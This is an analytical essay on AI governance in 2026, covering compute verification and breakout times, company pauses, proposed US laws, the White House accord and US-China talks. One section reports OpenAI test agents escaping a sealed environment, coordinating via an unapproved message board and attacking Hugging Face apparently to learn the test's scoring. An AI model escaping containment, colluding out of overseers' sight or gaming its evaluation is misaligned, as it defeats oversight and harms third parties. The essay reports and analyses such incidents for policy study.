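Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' task into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the system and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

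Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but achieves only 40% of that in practice because it spends time waiting for data. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 1,000 chips it would take a hundred times as long, about eight years, so nobody would bother.

Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient each year. After two years, a developer would need only a ninth of the compute to reach the same capability, so the 1,000 chips could finish in under 11 months. Ho and colleagues cite a similar estimate, a roughly tenfold drop every two years. The power figures below assume 130 MW per 100,000 chips.

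| Chips | Power | Time today | Time for the same capability in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 7,700 | 10 MW | About a year | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | About 8 years | Under 11 months |

The middle row shows the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. A site that small now needs only about a year to finish, and in two years it would need six weeks. Better chips could cut the six weeks to 16 days for a 10 MW site, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in chip performance per watt.

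The most capable models may stay easy to monitor, because their developers keep using more chips and more power. Developers that reach the same capabilities later will be harder to monitor. A dangerous capability will still be dangerous in two years, when many more organisations can afford it and satellites can no longer find them all.

A chip register would help if governments started one soon. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each year of delay adds more chips to that search. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out ordinary graphics cards and processors, which might eventually be good enough for AI work.

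The threefold improvement might not continue under an agreement, because researchers need large experiments to test new methods. A small secret project could also struggle to keep up with methods that leading companies don't publish. But inspectors would be unwise to rely on either possibility.

### How long should a limit last?

These numbers also affect how an agreement should end, a question most proposals postpone. Finke considers a cap on the compute used in any single training run, signed by China and the members of NATO. He expects progress to continue under the cap because algorithms and data would keep improving. If efficiency tripled every year, after five years a run at a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what now takes 243 times as much compute. To hold capability steady, governments would by then have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Only 100 chips, enough to fill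 a few cabinets, could complete a run of that size in four months.

The parties would also want to know when they could raise the cap. Finke thinks a condition for raising it should above all reflect whether the danger has fallen. It should also leave governments some freedom and be easy to verify, and it helps if an earlier treaty has used something similar. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have fallen by then, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

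Safety tests are also difficult to write. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would make a model give harmful answers to all ten test questions, and failed. When the model's developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days.

He therefore recommends giving governments time to work out the conditions. The cap would last five years while a new organisation proposed a replacement covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The plan is sensible, but it favours any country that wants the cap to end, because that country can refuse to agree to anything else.

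### Leaving, and breaking out

A country could also leave an agreement early. Many arms control treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" threaten a party's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and other governments still dispute whether it did so lawfully. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice but no reason. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on battleships lapsed at the end of 1936.

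Finke suggests a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would prefer no exit clause. But a government that is unsure how dangerous or useful AI will become might not sign without one.

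A notice period does not stop a country from cheating in secret. Suppose an agreement capped runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and China used the 1.12 million chips in Epoch AI's count for a run ten times larger. At the speeds in the worked example, the run would take 26 days. It would actually take longer because China's chips are scattered and many are weaker than the example assumes, but the United States has many more chips and could be quicker.

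The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that breakout, meaning the production of enough material for one bomb, would take about a year. An AI agreement that kept a country a year away from a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to limit it to about 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of the world's total. No country with a large AI industry would accept that limit, because it needs many more chips just to run models for ordinary customers.

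One alternative is to make the chips worse at training. Belfield describes limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would hinder large training runs much more than everyday use. Better methods of training across slow connections would make these limits less effective. Finke mentions, but does not rely on, a more drastic idea: each party would hold a key that could switch off the others' AI infrastructure if they cheated. That could stop a breakout within hours. It would also let Beijing shut down AI services in American hospitals during an unrelated dispute, and give Washington the same power over China.

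Without such a switch, the parties would need to notice cheating quickly and be able to respond. If inspectors saw within two days that a data centre had stopped serving its customers, governments would have a little over three weeks to decide what to do. Each government would probably keep a large cluster ready to start its own run, much as the 1946 plan would have spread atomic plants among countries. A cheater would then gain a lead of a few weeks. That lead is hardly worth breaking a treaty for if AI cannot yet improve itself without human help, but a government that expects recursive self-improvement might think it is.

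## What binds AI companies to each other and to the US government today?

No treaty limits what an AI company may train, so American developers are bound mainly by their own promises and by domestic law. They have made many promises, but Congress has not yet passed a safety law for frontier models.

### Promises before 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Unlike the nuclear operators' institute, the forum does not grade its members, and no regulator backs it.

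At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a joint commitment to limit the risks of their models. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise.

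### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The US government would have struggled to explain the attack if a foreign government had demanded an explanation that week.

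METR, an evaluation nonprofit, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which apparently aimed more to find out how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers.

The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is a guess, and he runs OpenAI's main rival, though he also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

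### What the specialists asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter of the same month, asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI research. It now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and Meta's chief scientist.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. This could matter a good deal in a stag hunt, because a company that wants to hold back needs to believe that its rivals do too. Schulman also wants companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort has to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

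In September, more than 20 scientists from companies and universities published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Even if this happens a year or two later, there is little time to draft and pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it.

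### The companies pause, separately

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this had "a real competitive cost" and that the company did not know whether other labs were following comparable standards. Within months OpenAI announced even more powerful models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*.

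Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, but that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

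*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Yet Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

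The pauses show that a company will sometimes make a sacrifice without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. But each company chose its own terms and can resume whenever it likes, so the pauses are not an agreement.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei argued in September for slowing down because of the break-in and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since the summer. He considers earlier calls for a pause mistaken because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

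He proposed three steps, which need not happen in this order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately promised to give evaluators access, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI followed. Evaluators could help companies coordinate by telling rivals whether a company is keeping a promise, without revealing how its models work. But thezvi finds that the companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

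On 30 November, with the Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later.

| | Amodei's proposed law | What Anthropic does now | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | When a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and before release | Has begun assessing training and internal use | Developers show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold |
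| Testing and audits | By an agency or licensed third party; regulators can block a model | Outside testing, but no regulator with power to block | Unspecified |
| Embedded evaluators | At every frontier company | Has begun working with them | Not mentioned, though OpenAI promised them in September |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend | 14 days, as a trial | None |
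| Pacing | Regulators block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Limits on how far AI may surpass people |

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, and that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, but would let an agency set the values. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

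thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the risk assessments would have much force. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own purposes. A company could comply with the reporting rules in the same way without changing how it worked.

### What a waiting period would do

The wait is the most original of the five principles. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs t days to build a new model with the help of the last one, and must first wait w days. The number of generations it can build in a year is

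365/(t + w).

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If a model takes half a year to develop, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If AI could build its successor in five days, the same wait would allow 19 generations a year, while a 60-day wait would allow fewer than six. Anthropic's trial may give its researchers some time to study a new model, but it would do little to control a fast cycle of AI building its successors.

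These calculations overstate the effect, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while it waited. The proposed law would cover only models that were much more capable than their predecessors, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The law would also exempt safety research, which is sensible, but a regulator would have to decide which work counted as safety, because a better way of training a model to follow instructions can also make it more useful.

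Anthropic presumably chose 14 days because it would fall too far behind its rivals if it alone waited 60. The longer wait would hurt it less if every rival had to wait too, which is the usual argument for legally requiring what companies say they already want.

### OpenAI's measuring stick

Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

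They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives each successive piece of text a probability before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave two successive pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

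A model's perplexity score depends on which text it reads and how the developer divides that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, so the other evaluations would have to detect much of the improvement. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them.

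Amodei's plan and OpenAI's would both stop developers from passing a threshold without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI's does not say who would enforce this or what role governments should have. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested an international authority that could inspect the largest projects, and perhaps an agreed limit on how much capabilities could grow each year. Altman describes the new proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

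### The White House accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system to let the government examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) attributes this to concern about cybersecurity. That month Amodei asked for mandatory tests that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

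The administration instead chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four layers of controls. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for these controls (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
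| Internal controls | Monitor its models and prevent them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee the repairs | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

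The dates let outsiders ask in January whether each company has hired its auditor. But the accord does not require anyone to delay or withhold a model, whatever the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or method. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

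Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. A company that lied about its controls might still face legal action, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that rule, is already investigating several AI companies.

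On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He said its main task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC and two other officials. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

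### The case for self-policing

Trump has defended this approach by warning that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, says companies might use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Both men say the government will enforce existing laws against bad conduct. The accord also leaves room for later legislation, with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

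Trying out controls before putting them into law makes some sense, since the companies know their own systems best and a detailed statute could soon be outdated. The accord also took effect much faster than a statute could have. But existing liability law mostly acts after someone has been harmed, which makes it a weak safeguard if the harm could be enormous. Amodei adds that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, even if the other five kept theirs.

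Illinois requires safety audits by law, so companies cannot opt out of them as they can leave the accord. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder to hire an incompetent one. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. The states will have stronger rules than the federal government until Congress either passes its own or overrides theirs.

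### Can competitors agree to slow down?

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but a joint decision to do so is legally risky. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies agreed to hold back progress and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

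Their main evidence is that the heads of three rival companies or laboratories publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite the July letter. This evidence looks weak, because agreeing that the industry should slow down is not a promise to do so, and the letter was a request for government help.

The law behind the complaint is more of an obstacle. A national society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would face much the same objection.

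The companies face less antitrust risk if they ask for a law. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition, and the plaintiffs do not object to such lobbying, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A compulsory 60-day wait would also avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

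CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei has asked for something smaller in the meantime, a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Crowell & Moring warns that even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. A president's approval does not by itself exempt a company from antitrust law.

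For now, companies that want to slow down have to act separately and hope that others follow. The lawsuit also gives them a reason to say less about their plans in public, which makes it harder for each to know whether the others are slowing down.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has more power over a company when it buys from that company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon replied that the law already governs these uses and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

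On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

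An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide military policy, but a company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The dispute gave other developers a reason to be wary of setting their own limits, since a competitor was ready to take the contract. The administration has tried much harder to remove one company's limits than to impose any on the industry.

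### Who would gain from binding rules?

Some critics suspect Amodei of serving his company's interests. Alberto notes that the September essay could be read as marketing for Anthropic's share listing, which followed in November. The shares rose 5% on the day of the second essay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), though this proves very little because the first week of trading had been volatile. Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, and it now has shareholders who may object if safety costs too much.

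The particular rules he proposes would not obviously favour Anthropic. The company says Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges into its systems, so it would lose a great deal, and more than rivals that rely less on their own models, if it could not use its newest model to build the next one.

Another complaint is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules, or the regulator, to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that such a law would shut out newcomers because only established companies could afford the lawyers it would require. Exempting smaller developers partly addresses this, but a start-up that grew into a frontier company would still face costs that today's leaders did not face at the same stage.

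Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This objection is harder to answer, because a regulator that can block a training run could use that power to help a favoured company or punish one that had annoyed the president. Anthropic's experience in February suggests that the danger is real. Amodei wants authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model. A company would probably also need a quick way to challenge the decision in court, because it could lose its lead during a delay of a few months even if it eventually won.

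## What have governments agreed with each other about AI?

Neither an American nor a Chinese law on frontier AI would bind the other country's developers, so common limits would need an agreement between the two governments. They have talked about AI since 2023 but have agreed on little, and part of what they agreed is not in writing.

### Why the first talks failed

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and held what the Los Angeles Times describes as the first high-level discussion between their countries about the dangers of AI. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line, and the presidents authorised further talks, which began in Geneva in May 2024.

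The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls on chips. The foreign ministry's director for American affairs, not a technology official, led the Chinese delegation, so Beijing may have wanted to talk about export controls from the start.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thinks they worried less about loss of control because China was focused on using AI in its industries. Daniel Remler, who was in Geneva for the State Department, doubts that China is so uninterested in human-level AI. He thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. Either way, a country that is behind and short of chips will want to discuss chips before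 limits.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is mutual restraint, but it was easy to agree to, since neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also doesn't cover AI systems that inform the decision, so one could still wrongly report incoming missiles to a president who then has minutes to respond. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest.

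### From Beijing to the September agreement

That changed when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The model was so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic had restricted access to it. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency line. Aalok Mehta of the research institute CSIS said there was still very little support in Washington for formal talks with China on governing AI. At the May summit, the two governments set up bodies to discuss trade and investment, but they did not agree on a channel for AI until September.

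Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

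Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly talked about his new name for it. He ruled out sharing American advances because the United States was so far ahead. The agreement therefore covers only information exchange.

### Is the incident channel running?

The AI channel that the United States and China agreed to establish is apparently not working yet. InfoCom pointed out that the September announcement gave no starting date. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as a channel the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The presidents were supposed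 to settle the details in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel works.

The two governments also haven't defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. July's break-in at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

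Triolo adds that each government would first need a law requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents were behind the July attack. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

This delay could matter more once the channel exists. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese power station, and Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose it also believes that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents, but that an attacker would send one only 10% of the time. If a warning arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

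(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 3%.

If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 53%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why an early warning is more convincing than a later excuse, since an attacker would offer an excuse too. They also show that having a channel can make silence look like a sign of guilt. If the developer hasn't noticed what its agents are doing, Beijing could mistake an accident for an attack, so the reporting law is as important as the channel.

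Contact in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology sensibly suggest that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine messages about small incidents would help to form that habit, which is a reason to prefer Triolo's lower threshold.

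### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

When Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on safety. Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" earlier that day, but after the meeting he said that both presidents saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When a reporter asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. His two positions are compatible if each country chooses its own safeguards, but that would involve little coordination.

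The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering only major military operations. That narrower version would leave out most military decisions, because armies make thousands of small decisions for every major one.

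Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but rests on one official's account of a conversation.

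A rule that a human must be involved may also change little in practice, because an officer could comply by approving a list of targets without time to check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, and he fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. He wants governments to define which decisions humans must make.

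At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI. The United States and China were among those that did not sign.

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence. Bessent says they are ordering few because China wants to develop its own chips. Until last month, though, a Chinese company could often rent better chips located in another country. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since nothing was shipped to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

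The rule of 16 November changes this. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800, and the limit is

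12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is close to the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the number at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is correct for a newer model with a score of around 36,000.

At the speeds used earlier, 760 H100-class chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to serve customers or run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model. This limit will weaken as algorithms improve. If they became three times more efficient every year, then by late 2028 the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 14 months.

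Data centres must also check who ultimately owns their customers. If a centre refuses to supply this information, the law presumes that the chip supplier knew of any forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because American officials think chips are more likely to be diverted to China from there. These records could one day help inspectors build a chip register, although the US government wants them for a different purpose.

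China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

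Washington may not have timed the rule as a message to Beijing. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes it to a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying, which China denies. But Beijing has reason to link chips and safety whatever Washington intended. In October, when the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry asked the US to lift such restrictions and make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Geneva talks went wrong in roughly the same way, and since Bessent wants the dialogue to cover testing methods and human control, the two sides could again arrive with different agendas.

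Export controls against China involve some coordination among allies. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment used in chip factories, restricted their own exports after American pressure. Each country gives up sales on the understanding that the others will too. The controls are not coordination with China, which has agreed to nothing and gets nothing in return.

### Two views of global rules

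The Trump administration objects in principle to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI.

China wants an international AI body and has offered to host it. In November 2025 Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing countries build up their own AI, The Daily Jagran reported. He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

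Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States wants to protect its lead, while China would gain from shared technology and from forums in which developing countries have many votes. Open-source AI also spreads Chinese models. Xi may be sincere in calling for human control, but he hasn't proposed a limit that would bind Chinese developers. Other governments may be more willing to accept limits. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, though Canada has no frontier developer to restrain.

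### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The wider summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate but set no limits. It was still an achievement for the two rivals to acknowledge the danger in the same document, and no later summit has achieved much more.

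At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies made their joint commitment, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. China did not sign that statement. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment and access. China was among about 60 signatories to a statement supporting inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation. A year later, in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

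The number of signatories tripled as the promises became vaguer. The summits' names changed too, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. Most countries will never train a frontier model and reasonably care more about access than about thresholds, so this shift isn't simply a failure. But the few countries that do train such models have used the larger meetings to avoid discussing limits.

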